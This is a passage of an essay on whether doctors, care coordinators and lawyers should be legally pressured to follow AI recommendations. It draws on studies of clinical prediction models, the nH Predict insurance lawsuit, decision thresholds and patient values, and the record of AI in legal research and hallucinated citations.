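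She compares AI with drugs. Doctors who prescribe a drug may not know the details of its trials, but they can rely on it having met clear standards of safety and effectiveness. The certification that lets a company sell an AI system in Britain or the European Union does not offer the same assurance. Doctors often can't tell whether the training data included patients like theirs. They also can't tell whether the system is better than they are, since a system that beats the average doctor may not beat a specialist. The study of emergency scans gives this second worry some support, because the only misses the AI system caught were those of trainees.

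A duty to use a system should therefore arise, in Berz's view, only after three things have happened:

- Regulators have approved it for the purpose.
- A respected body, such as England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), has endorsed it.
- Doctors have information about its intended scope, its data and its limits.

A duty to follow a particular recommendation would also require that the system be suitable for the patient and that the doctor be able to understand, in medical terms, why the system made the recommendation.

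Once these conditions hold, Berz thinks a doctor who departs from an endorsed system has to explain why, and "mere unease or anecdotal dissatisfaction" is not enough. She could point out that the patient differs from those the system was designed for, that the patient made an informed choice to refuse it, or that researchers have found bias in its training data. So Berz disagrees with Froomkin and colleagues mainly about when the pressure should start. After a body like NICE has endorsed a system, an unexplained override would be risky on either view.

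The demand for explanations is the weakest part of her proposal. Doctors prescribe some drugs because trials show that they work, even though nobody fully understands why. Explanations also may not help doctors notice errors, and in Sarah Jabbour's experiment they hardly did. If a system has been shown to work on patients like the one being treated, a doctor has good reason to take its advice seriously even without being able to follow its reasoning.

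Berz makes a more useful suggestion, that the screen should show each score with the uncertainty around it, the features that drove it, and a warning if the patient falls outside the range of the training data. If the screen shows only "malignancy risk: 0.72", the doctor has to guess whether the score applies to her patient. The warning would help her estimate *q*.

### Statistics and the single patient

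Berz also relies on an old difficulty in the law of evidence, which the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen illustrated with a well-known example in 1977. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid. The probability that a randomly chosen spectator did not pay is 50.1%. If a court required only a probability above one half, the organiser could win against all thousand spectators, including the 499 who paid. Most people feel that the organiser should have to produce some evidence about the particular spectator.

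English judges have met the same problem when deciding what caused a disease. In *XYZ v Schering Health Care* (2002), women sued over contraceptive pills that they said had given them blood clots. A newer pill probably caused a given woman's clot only if it more than doubled the risk compared with an older pill. For example, if 10 women in 100,000 would have had a clot on the older pill and 25 have one on the newer pill, the newer pill accounts for 15 of the 25. The judge found that the newer pills multiplied the risk by about 1.7, and the women lost. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), which concerned a cancer caused by asbestos, Lord Phillips was reluctant to base findings about causation on such data at all while scientists could not explain how the disease arises.

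Berz argues that figures about an AI system have the same limitation. They describe a population, while a negligence claim concerns one doctor and one patient. A claimant would have to show that the system's superiority was decisive in her case, which Berz thinks would rarely be possible.

One reply is that the doctor's judgment is statistical too. When a radiologist says that a certain kind of shadow is usually harmless, she is generalising from the patients she remembers. That sample is smaller than the system's, nobody recorded it carefully, and she may never have learned how some of the cases ended. The NICE guidance that Berz would let courts rely on also comes largely from studies of populations. If group data could not guide decisions about individuals, doctors would have very little evidence to use.

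The reply is right about treatment decisions. The rodeo organiser and the women in *XYZ* wanted a court to rule on something that had already happened and make somebody pay for it. A doctor has to choose before anyone knows the answer, and refusing to use probabilities would not make her choice fairer to the patient. The evidential gap also matters less after an override, since the records may show what the system recommended for that patient.

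Part of Berz's argument is right, because a doctor may have information about the patient that the system lacks. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema on a given night. Someone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. That is still a statistical judgment, but it is based on a more suitable group, people with broken legs, who seldom go to the cinema. The few bail judges who did better than their algorithm seem to have done so partly by using information it lacked.

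Courts could ask whether the doctor knew of a specific way in which the patient differed from those on whom the system's accuracy was established. This is a better question than whether the evidence is statistical. A radiologist would need more than a general distrust of averages, such as knowledge that the patient had surgery where the system marked a tumour.

### Systems that missed very sick patients

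Berz cites a 2025 study by Tanmoy Sarkar Pias and colleagues as evidence that AI systems can fail when patients are unusual. The researchers tested models that use hospital records to predict which patients will die. The predicted risk of death should rise sharply when a patient's vital signs become dangerous, but the models missed about two-thirds of the critical conditions in the tests. Berz's explanation is that the models are trained on past records and capture little of the underlying physiology.

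She describes these as widely used hospital models that failed to detect critical injuries. That sounds more alarming than the result is, because the researchers generated the test cases to probe the models' weaknesses. The two-thirds figure isn't the rate at which hospitals miss real patients. The result is still a useful warning about average scores. If very few patients in the data have extremely abnormal readings, a model can miss those readings, which any doctor would notice, and still do well on average.

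A better-known failure involved real patients. Hundreds of hospitals used a model sold by Epic, an American hospital-records software company, to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. When they compared a randomly chosen patient with sepsis to one without, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher score 63% of the time. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, and guessing would achieve 50%.

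At the alert threshold the researchers tested, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. It raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays, and 88% of those alerts were false. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time, so doctors had little to gain from it. Epic revised the model in 2022 and began advising hospitals to train it on their own data before using it.

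In this case the model served a whole hospital badly. A court that trusted the company's figures might have found it negligent to ignore the model, and the Michigan doctors would then have had to act on thousands of false alerts. Testing a system in the places where doctors will use it is therefore at least as important as breaking down its results by type of patient.

Both studies concern older prediction models, which use a limited set of measurements. A newer system that can also process a doctor's notes may pick up an unusual fact that should change the prediction for that patient. The studies are good evidence that a high average can conceal serious failures, but they don't show how often current systems fail.

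### Care coordinators and a 1% target

A lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth concerns people who say an algorithm's forecast determined when their care should end. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that cover older Americans in place of government insurance. Its subsidiary naviHealth developed the algorithm, nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The alleged pressure on staff came from managers, not from negligence law.

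The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. UnitedHealth accepts that he had the fractures and appealed, and that it did not cover the later care.

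The rest is mostly in dispute. The plaintiffs allege in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) that nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar people among six million past patients. They say UnitedHealth used the result to decide when to stop paying, regardless of what the patient's doctors advised. They also allege that managers set a target of keeping nursing-home stays within 1% of the forecast, and disciplined or dismissed staff who departed from it.

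Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, says internal naviHealth documents reported by the news site STAT showed the 1% target. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the allegations about the target and the discipline. In the parties' *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), the company says physicians made the decisions the plaintiffs challenge. A spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* called the tool a guide that helps inform families and caregivers about the care a patient may need.

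If the target existed, its effect depended heavily on whether managers applied it to each patient or to the average of many patients. For a patient with a forecast of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Nobody can predict one person's recovery that precisely, so a target for each patient would have left staff no discretion. A target for the average would have allowed exceptions, but a coordinator who gave one patient an extra week would have had to make up the time by sending others home early.

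The plaintiffs base their often-repeated claim that the model has a 90% error rate on the share of denials that were reversed after patients challenged them. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the figure can't be applied to patients who didn't appeal. The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but their source is a study of a different kind of insurance. Potter reports that across all Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023, patients appealed about 12% of refusals to approve care in advance and won more than 80% of those appeals. Roughly one refusal in ten was therefore overturned, and it is unknown how many of the others were wrong.

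No court has decided whether the allegations are true. A judge dismissed five of the seven claims in February 2025 but let the plaintiffs continue with two based on their insurance contracts. Those two claims concern whether UnitedHealth let clinical staff and physicians make the decisions, as its documents had told members it would. The plaintiffs can therefore win without proving that the forecasts were inaccurate.

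In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and how the company evaluated and paid its care coordinators. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) expressly leaves open whether the tool made coverage decisions. It also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusals of this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase fits the plaintiffs' account, but naviHealth might have refused more care for reasons other than the tool.

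In May 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask permission to sue on behalf of all affected members, and scheduled the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. In September, the magistrate judge allowed UnitedHealth to add another defence and asked both sides to propose new dates, according to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026). Humana, another insurer that used naviHealth, faces a similar lawsuit.

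Even if the plaintiffs prove all their claims, the case would be an imperfect guide to negligence law. An insurer saves money when a stay is short, and nobody has shown that nH Predict forecasts patients' needs better than their doctors do. A doctor also has some legal reason to resist bad advice, because a patient injured by it can sue her. But a coordinator who risks her job by departing from a forecast has the same problem as a doctor who fears a lawsuit for overriding an AI system. Both may see that a patient is an exception but follow the system anyway to protect themselves.

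### Rare diseases and edge cases

Doctors are often bad at unusual cases as well. Many see a given rare disease once or twice in a career, if at all, while an AI system may have learned from thousands of published examples. Berz notes that a Microsoft system tested in 2025 correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of case studies, and that experienced physicians got less than a quarter as many right. The cases came from a medical journal that publishes them because they are difficult. The physicians were at a disadvantage because they could not look anything up or ask a colleague. Still, the result is a strong reason not to assume that a doctor's judgment is safer whenever a case is unusual.

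An edge case is a case unlike those on which a system was trained or tested, so the system's average performance is a poor guide to it. A rare disease is not necessarily an edge case, because a system trained on a textbook may easily diagnose a textbook example. A common disease may be an edge case if the patient has an implant that interferes with the scan. A rule that let doctors override AI whenever a patient was unusual would protect some patients and deprive others of a correct diagnosis.

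### Limiting the duty to tested groups

Courts could instead require doctors to follow a system only for groups of patients on whom it has proved better than doctors. In the example of 1,000 patients, that would produce the full gain of 65. Berz's proposal could work this way if the endorsing body listed the groups its endorsement covered. The law would then put no pressure on doctors to follow the system for anyone else.

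This would work well for large groups but not for small ones. Suppose a trial of 1,000 patients includes ten from some group, and the system is right about six of them. Its true accuracy for the group could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%, so it might be far worse than a doctor who is right 85% of the time, or slightly better. For a group that makes up one patient in 1,000, researchers would need 100,000 patients to find 100 members, which is almost the size of the Swedish breast-screening trial. Patients with the rarest conditions would stay outside the duty for years. Some of them would be worse off as a result, because the system may be better than their doctors even though nobody has proved it.

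Every patient also belongs to many groups, defined by age, sex, other illnesses and the make of the scanner. After an injury, a lawyer for either side could search for a combination of these groups in which the system had done unusually well or badly, and might find one that was due only to chance. The limits of any legal duty to follow the system would therefore have to be set in advance.

Disclosure rules could discourage hospitals from checking whether an AI system is less reliable for some patients. Berz argues that if a system is known to be less reliable for a patient's group, her doctor may have to tell her so under *Montgomery*. If nobody has tested the system on the group and there is no known problem, the doctor may not have to mention it. The distinction is reasonable, since doctors can't warn patients about every theoretical risk. But a hospital that never checks will have less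 to disclose, so regulators or endorsing bodies should probably require the checks.

### Doctors who see too many exceptions

Some doctors will also claim exceptions that don't exist. In 1989 Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed research comparing clinicians with statistical formulas. They concluded that clinicians who could override a formula found too many exceptions and made more wrong corrections than right ones. In the example of 1,000 patients, the doctor who mistakes 270 others for members of the group makes 913 correct decisions.

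Doctors can also miss a tool's errors in a group of patients they can easily identify. Anaesthetists could see which of their patients had dark skin, but that did not tell them when an oximeter's reading was too high. Doctors may likewise use an AI system for years and learn little about where it fails. It makes more sense for hospitals and manufacturers to look for these failures and warn doctors about them than to expect each doctor to discover them.

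No list of weak spots will be complete, so the law still has to allow for a doctor who notices something new. Berz suggests that hospitals could send a serious disagreement to a second doctor, or eventually to a standing panel. This takes time that an emergency may not allow, and a colleague may share the first doctor's mistake. But a doctor who can name what is different about the patient, and whose colleague agrees that it matters, has a much better reason to override the AI than one who only feels uneasy. A court could protect that kind of override without protecting every one based on a hunch.

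## Value judgments inside a medical recommendation

A doctor may also have good reason to depart from a system's recommendation even when its predictions about the patient are accurate. The predictions give the probability of each outcome, but choosing a treatment also requires deciding how much each outcome matters, and two patients with identical test results may disagree about that.

### When a 30% risk is high enough

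Suppose a surgeon has removed a tumour, and an AI system puts the chance that some cancer remains at 30%. Chemotherapy would help if cancer remains. If none does, the patient would suffer the side effects for nothing. Let *B* be the benefit of treating someone who needs it, *H* the harm of treating someone who does not, and *p* the probability that this patient needs it. Treatment is worthwhile when

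p × B > (1 − p) × H, or p > H ÷ (H + B)

This is the same arithmetic as the threshold for a useful override, applied to the patient's disease instead of the doctor's judgment. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) credits it to the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. They later worked out when a doctor should order another test before deciding whether to treat, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980).

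One patient wants above all to survive, so she gives the benefit four times the weight of the harm. With *H* = 1 and *B* = 4, the threshold is 0.2, so at a 30% risk she should have chemotherapy. Another patient, a pianist, gives the harm and the benefit equal weight because the drug may leave her fingers numb, which would end her career. With *H* = 1 and *B* = 1, the threshold is 0.5, so she should decline. Treating 100 people at this risk would benefit 30 and harm 70. That is a net gain of 50 by the first patient's values and a net loss of 40 by the pianist's.

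The two women don't disagree about the 30%, so better evidence for that figure would not lead them to the same choice. If the developer set the system to recommend chemotherapy above 20%, the system will recommend it to both. A rule that penalised departures from the recommendation would push the pianist's doctor to apply the developer's view of how much numb fingers matter.

The conflict arises only for patients between the two thresholds. At 5% neither woman should have chemotherapy, and at 90% both should. A more accurate system should move more patients towards one end or the other, so that these values change the answer for fewer of them. But some choices depend on values even when the diagnosis is certain. A man with incurable cancer may want more months of life or fewer days in hospital, and his doctor can't learn which from a scan.

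Djulbegovic and colleagues add the patient's values to the formula. In an invented example, a blood thinner prevents 80% of repeat clots and causes a serious bleed in 2% of patients. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, the drug is worthwhile when the risk of another clot is above 2.5% (2% ÷ 0.8). For a patient who considers a bleed three times as bad as a clot, the threshold is 7.5%.

### How values get into a system

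A built-in value judgment is a choice about which outcomes matter, and how much, that is already fixed in a system's target, training data or decision threshold.

The target is the outcome that a system predicts. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. Its target was the cost of each patient's care, used as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Correcting this would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

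The mistake was to treat cost as if it were need, so predicting cost more accurately would not have solved the problem. A doctor would have been right to ignore the ranking to help a very sick patient with low past bills.

Targets can also be too narrow for an individual patient. McDougall's *Computer knows best?* (2019) reports that IBM's Watson for Oncology ranked cancer treatments by how long patients survived without the disease. A doctor could look up the side effects of each treatment, but a patient's wish to avoid them did not change the ranking.

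Values also enter through the data. Hospital records show what doctors did, and doctors may have done it partly because insurers paid for it. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* gives the hypothetical example of a 60-year-old man with back pain. A system shaped by a hospital that charges for each service recommends an MRI scan, while one tuned by an insurer recommends waiting and physiotherapy. Either recommendation could be medically reasonable. Chatbots also learn from answers that people hired by the developer write and rank. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, note that OpenAI used only about 40 contractors to tune InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

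Developers also have to choose which facts about a patient to use. Until 2021, guidelines adjusted a standard estimate of kidney function according to whether the patient was Black. The adjustment was meant to make the estimate more accurate, but critics objected that it could delay Black patients' eligibility for a transplant. An American task force then recommended an equation that leaves out race, to balance accuracy against fairness.

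The threshold is the easiest of these choices to measure. Early in 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer service, sent fewer than half of emergency cases to hospital. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the cause was poor diagnosis or too high a threshold. The original service was no longer available, so they tested GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind it, and several others. For each of 576 written cases, 64 of them emergencies, they asked a model how likely the patient was to need emergency care and, separately, what the patient should do.

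The models distinguished the cases well, assigning a random emergency a higher probability than a random non-emergency 95–99% of the time. Yet ChatGPT Health had caught only 48% of emergencies and raised false alarms in about 10% of non-emergencies. The other companies' models and GPT-5.4 caught 94–100% of emergencies and raised false alarms in 12–28% of non-emergencies.

Yamin and colleagues then told the models how much worse a missed emergency was than a needless referral. A ratio of five to one implies referring patients when the chance of an emergency is above about 17%, and a ratio of ten to one lowers that threshold to about 9%. With these instructions, GPT-5-mini caught roughly 50% more emergencies without making more needless referrals.

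That result is encouraging, but a threshold that was simply too high doesn't quite explain it, because lowering a threshold normally produces more false alarms. Part of the failure was probably inconsistency. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that the service caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed at the same false-alarm rate. Still, the default trade-off varied between models, and even with how much a model reasoned before answering. A hospital that installed one of these models would have adopted a threshold without knowing what it was.

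### What language models recommend when values conflict

Isaac Kohane, a Harvard researcher in medical computing, and his colleagues have measured such defaults across many kinds of decision. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026), they used 50 dilemmas that physicians had reviewed. In one, a doctor must choose between holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily and discharging the patient. Each option favours some of four values over others: the patient's autonomy, the patient's benefit, avoiding harm, and fairness. The researchers put every case once to each of 25 American physicians and ten times to each of 12 language models.

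The physicians often disagreed. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of them chose the same option. Individual models, however, typically gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. This consistency, which is usually desirable in a medical tool, means that a model would give every patient the same answer to a question on which competent doctors are split.

The researchers also estimated how much weight each value carried. Autonomy gets a high weight if someone keeps choosing the option that respects the patient's wishes, even when another option is safer. Eight of the 12 models fell within the range of the individual physicians. The other four, GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro, gave autonomy 6–13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group.

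These percentages are rough, because they depend on which values the researchers thought each option served. When other physicians relabelled the options, the most heavily weighted value stayed the same for only six of the 12 models, although GPT 5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro remained the furthest from the physicians. The panel members were volunteers, mostly from academic hospitals. Newer model versions may also behave differently. OpenAI paid for part of the research, which makes the unflattering result for its own model more credible.

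A poor default would matter less if a model changed its advice once a patient said what she wanted. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested four models on a cancer case and a heart case, adding patient statements such as "quality of life matters more to me than length of life." The models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their advice moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a scale from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive).

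It is hard to know whether that is too little, because the same treatment may be best under either set of values and the models in this small pilot rated their own advice. But a sentence acknowledging the patient's preferences should not reassure a doctor that the advice reflects them, because the models included one whether or not their advice changed.

### Asking the patient first

McDougall, a bioethicist at the University of Melbourne, argues that an AI system should rank treatments by the patient's values from the start. If those values are considered only after the ranking is made, the patient is responding to someone else's priorities. She fears that medicine, which has moved away from "doctor knows best", will slip into "computer knows best". She proposes value-flexible AI, which would rank treatments differently for patients with different goals.

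A doctor and patient can treat an AI's ranking of options as advice they are free to reject, as long as rejecting it has no bad consequences for the doctor. Under liability pressure, the doctor has a personal reason to present the top option as the only sensible one.

A value-flexible system would have to find out what *H* and *B* are for each patient. Yu and colleagues describe several established methods, including the standard gamble. In this method, the patient imagines choosing between living with a condition for certain and having a treatment that will either restore full health or kill her. If she would accept up to a 10% risk of death, life with the condition is worth 0.9 to her, where full health is 1 and death is 0. People's answers can change with the wording of the question, so a system should not treat one answer as final.

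Some wishes are also too specific for any general setting to capture. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* gives the example of Alice, who would choose a longer life over comfort only if chemotherapy would keep her alive to see her granddaughter born. Even if her doctor, Bob, knows that a system aims to maximise survival, he may be unable to tell whether its recommendation suits her. An estimate of how long she is likely to live with each treatment would help him more.

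### The right to refuse

British law already gives the pianist some protection under *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, a 2015 UK Supreme Court decision. Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, was expecting a large baby. Diabetic mothers face a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders will be too wide to pass through the pelvis. Her obstetrician did not mention this risk because she thought that women who heard about it would ask for a caesarean, and that caesareans were not in their interests. The baby's shoulder became stuck, and a lack of oxygen in the 12 minutes before delivery left him with cerebral palsy.

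The obstetrician was right that such a severe injury was very unlikely, with a chance below 0.1% even when the baby's shoulders stuck. But the court held that Montgomery was entitled to decide whether to run the risk, and that she would probably have chosen a caesarean.

The resulting duty to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives depends partly on the individual patient. A risk is material if the doctor should realise it would matter to that patient, even if most people would ignore it. The judges added that materiality "cannot be reduced to percentages". Lady Hale wrote that the *Bolam* test, which compares a doctor's conduct with what responsible doctors would do, becomes "quite inapposite" once value judgments are involved.

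The pianist's doctor should therefore tell her about the numbness, especially if the doctor knows what she does for a living. If she then declines chemotherapy, the doctor has not substituted a personal opinion for the system's. An adult with the capacity to decide may refuse treatment, and a duty to follow AI could not require a doctor to override that refusal. Yu and colleagues wrote that legal scholars were still working on the question of liability for overriding AI because of a patient's values, but in Britain an informed refusal should be a strong defence.

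The protection is weaker if the doctor steers the conversation. A doctor who fears being sued could mention the numbness and then make refusal sound reckless. The court required a real dialogue and warned that a signature on a consent form is not enough, but a patient may struggle to prove later what tone her doctor took.

It is also weaker when a patient wants something the system advises against. Lady Hale noted that a patient cannot force a doctor to offer treatment the doctor considers futile or inappropriate. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the same court held that the *Bolam* test does apply to deciding which alternatives are reasonable. If responsible doctors come to rely on an AI system to make that judgment, they may never tell the patient about an option it ranks low.

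### Doctors have values too

Doctors impose their own values without AI, as Montgomery's obstetrician did, and those values differ widely. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* describes a case in which a young woman in hospital with anorexia refuses food supplements. When clinicians were asked whether to feed her by tube against her will, 47% put her autonomy first and 53% put preventing harm first. Fourteen language models were also split. Chandak and colleagues cite research in which physicians' beliefs about proper treatment predicted regional differences in American health spending better than patients' preferences did.

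Written guidelines can also contain hidden value judgments. Djulbegovic and colleagues could not tell how guideline writers had chosen their cut-offs for a high or low risk of another blood clot. If a doctor ignores AI, the patient may get a recommendation based on the doctor's or a committee's values instead of the developer's.

This is a good reply to anyone who wants to keep such systems out of hospitals, but a weaker defence of penalising doctors who depart from them. A patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can sometimes find another doctor. If the law pushes both doctors to follow the same system, the second opinion will match the first. Chandak and colleagues found no clear evidence that values varied less among models than among physicians, but a patient usually encounters only the model her hospital has chosen.

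A model's values are at least easier to inspect than a doctor's. Yamin and colleagues inferred each model's priorities from 1,248 cases, more than any doctor would sit through. Kohane and others have proposed a "Values In the Model" label, which would disclose tendencies such as favouring aggressive treatment or saving money. The label would help a hospital choose a system, but it would not settle what Bob should do for Alice.

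Developers and users can also change a model's values, though not yet reliably. In *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Kohane (2024) asked three models which of two patients a doctor should see first and compared their answers with his own. Agreement was poor, at 0.17 to 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After he showed the models 100 of his decisions, agreement rose to 0.26 for one model and fell to 0.14 and 0.05 for the other two.

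The models in Yamin's 2026 study did better when given an explicit ratio of harms. Several followed it closely, but the Claude models adjusted less than instructed, and the smallest models hardly adjusted when they answered without reasoning first. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) reports Kohane's view that developers can and should tune models to local values. But someone still has to choose the setting, and an insurer might choose one that few patients would accept.

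AI might also be better than a hurried doctor at finding out what patients want. McDougall sees this as an opportunity, since few clinicians consistently involve patients in decisions. The evidence is still thin. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* cites two reviews. One covered 39 publications that were too varied to combine. The other covered 26 studies, in which patients often found AI decision aids useful while clinicians worried about bias and outdated information. If a system did identify a patient's values well, its advice would be closer to the patient's own choice, so a doctor would need a better reason to depart from it.

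### A duty to know the risk

None of this is an argument against a duty to consult a good estimate of risk. The pianist needs the 30% figure as much as the other patient does, and a doctor who never looks it up can't give her an informed choice. Liability pressure ought to discourage doctors from replacing it with a guess of 5% for no specific reason. But the estimate has to be of something that matters to patients. A duty to consult a forecast of patients' medical bills as a measure of how ill they were would have harmed many Black patients.

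A duty to follow a treatment recommendation is much harder to defend, because it would also penalise a doctor who accepted the 30% estimate and then acted on the pianist's values. A court could distinguish the two doctors if their notes recorded the estimate, what each doctor told the patient and what she chose.

*Ethics of AI in Medicine* similarly argues that the danger of "machine paternalism" is greatest when a system recommends treatment rather than diagnoses. The distinction is useful but imperfect, since a system that flags a suspicious scan also has a threshold. The danger depends on whether reasonable people would disagree about acting on the flag. A second look at a scan barely burdens the patient. If *H* is 1 and *B* is 1,000, the threshold is about 0.1%, and halving *B* raises it only to about 0.2%. Almost any patient whose scan the system flags would want the second look, so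 a duty to take it imposes very little on anyone.

In an emergency, the patient may be unconscious, with nobody available to say what she would want. The decision then has to rest on someone else's values, and a threshold that a professional body has debated and published is probably better than one that depends on which doctor is on duty.

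## Discretion and the clients of lawyers and other advisers

Doctors and patients usually agree on the goal, and a biopsy or a later scan will often show whether the doctor was right. Lawyers seldom have either advantage. One client may want as much money as possible, while another mainly wants the dispute to end. The outcome also depends on an opponent, and nobody can rerun a trial to see whether different advice would have won it.

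This makes it harder to establish that an AI system is statistically superior, the starting premise of the argument for liability pressure. Some legal questions have answers that anyone can check, such as whether a precedent exists or when a filing is due. But if a lawyer rejects a system's advice to settle and the client loses at trial, the loss doesn't show that the system was right, because a client with a 60% chance of winning still loses 40% of the time.

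### How AI compares with lawyers

AI does very well on legal questions that have definite answers. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared three legal research products and ChatGPT with lawyers who researched by traditional methods. Both groups answered the same 200 questions, and assessors judged whether each answer was correct, rested on valid sources and was clear enough to send to a client (Scott, *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds*, 2025). The AI products beat the lawyers and scored within four points of each other (LawNext, *Vals AI’s latest benchmark finds legal and general AI now outperform lawyers*, 2025). The lawyers did better on issues that needed more nuance.

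A 2026 Stanford study had a similar result against stronger human competitors. Sixteen law professors wrote answers to 40 questions about contract law and then graded answers without knowing who or what had written them. Toohey's *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (2026) reports that AI answers won 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons with professors' answers. The professors also flagged AI answers as misleading or harmful far less often than their colleagues' answers, according to Scottish Legal News' *Invitation to cheat*. Newer models are better still. On LegalBench, a large set of legal reasoning tasks, Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* gives a top score of 88.56% in October 2026, with the three best models less than 0.3 points apart.

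None of these tests involved a client. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), written for the Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes court records, describes a test that the legal AI company Harvey ran on AI-written briefs. The strongest models sometimes conceded points the client did not need to give up, dropped good arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. Hicks suggests having a lawyer who knows the client and the case guard against weak arguments.

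In June 2026, Garfield AI, an English law firm that uses software to recover small debts, beat a solicitor and a barrister at trial. Australasian Lawyer's *AI law firm wins at trial in a claimed world first* (2026) describes the win as a possible milestone. One win is weak evidence of the quality of the lawyering, because a mediocre lawyer with a strong case can beat an excellent one with a weak case. A fair comparison would require researchers to assign similar disputes to AI and to lawyers at random and compare the clients' outcomes.

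### Pressure to use AI and penalties for trusting it

Judges have occasionally nudged lawyers towards using AI. The best-known example is *Cass v 1410088 Ontario Inc* (2018), an Ontario ruling on legal costs. Above the Law's *Judge penalizes lawyers for not using artificial intelligence* (2019) recounts that a woman sued after slipping in a tavern, and the building's owner won. The owner's lawyers then asked the court to order her to pay their fees, including $900 for legal research. She objected that the precedents were free online. The judge refused the $900, noting that the case needed only "basic legal knowledge", according to CAN-TECH Law's *Nine Hundred Dollar legal research charge disallowed on costs motion* (2019). He added that with AI the lawyers would no doubt have spent much less time preparing.

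Lawyers have given that remark more weight than it deserves. CRIV Blog's *In Canada, Artificial Intelligence is coming… for your legal research fees?* (2018) notes that it was probably not part of the binding reasoning. Law Times' *Judge says AI could have been used* reports that the judge cut the starting figure for expenses by $11,404.08 for several reasons, of which research was only one. First Reference discusses the case alongside *Drummond v Cadillac Fairview*, in which another Ontario judge commented on AI and legal research. Both judges were deciding how much of the winner's legal bill the loser should pay, not whether anyone had been negligent. If the lawyers in *Cass* had already billed their client for the research, the client bore the loss.

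Judges have been far harsher on lawyers who trusted AI too much. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers over a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had invented. By 23 November 2026, the Paris researcher Damien Charlotin had 2,334 cases in his database of court decisions about such material (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people who represented themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. A British tracker run by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 cases in October, some of them only suspected (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

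The problem seems to be shrinking. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first half or so of the fourth. He mainly credits better models and tools, and doesn't think the total is large. Since lawyers are using AI more, the share of filings with invented cases has probably fallen faster than the count.

The penalties can still be severe. On 24 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a lawyer who had been dishonest about citing four invented cases. She had also neglected clients and misled courts in other ways, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ended a case as a sanction for false AI citations and later ordered the lawyer to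 pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. Such a sanction also hurts the client, who loses without a ruling on the merits.

These two kinds of pressure are compatible. The judge in *Cass* wanted lawyers to consult AI because it saves time, and judges in the citation cases punished lawyers who relied on it without checking. Neither position supports a duty to follow AI. Invented cases are also the easiest mistakes to catch. As they become rarer, a larger share of the remaining errors will be like the needless concessions in Harvey's test, which a lawyer can recognise only if she knows what her client wants.

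### Who decides whether to settle

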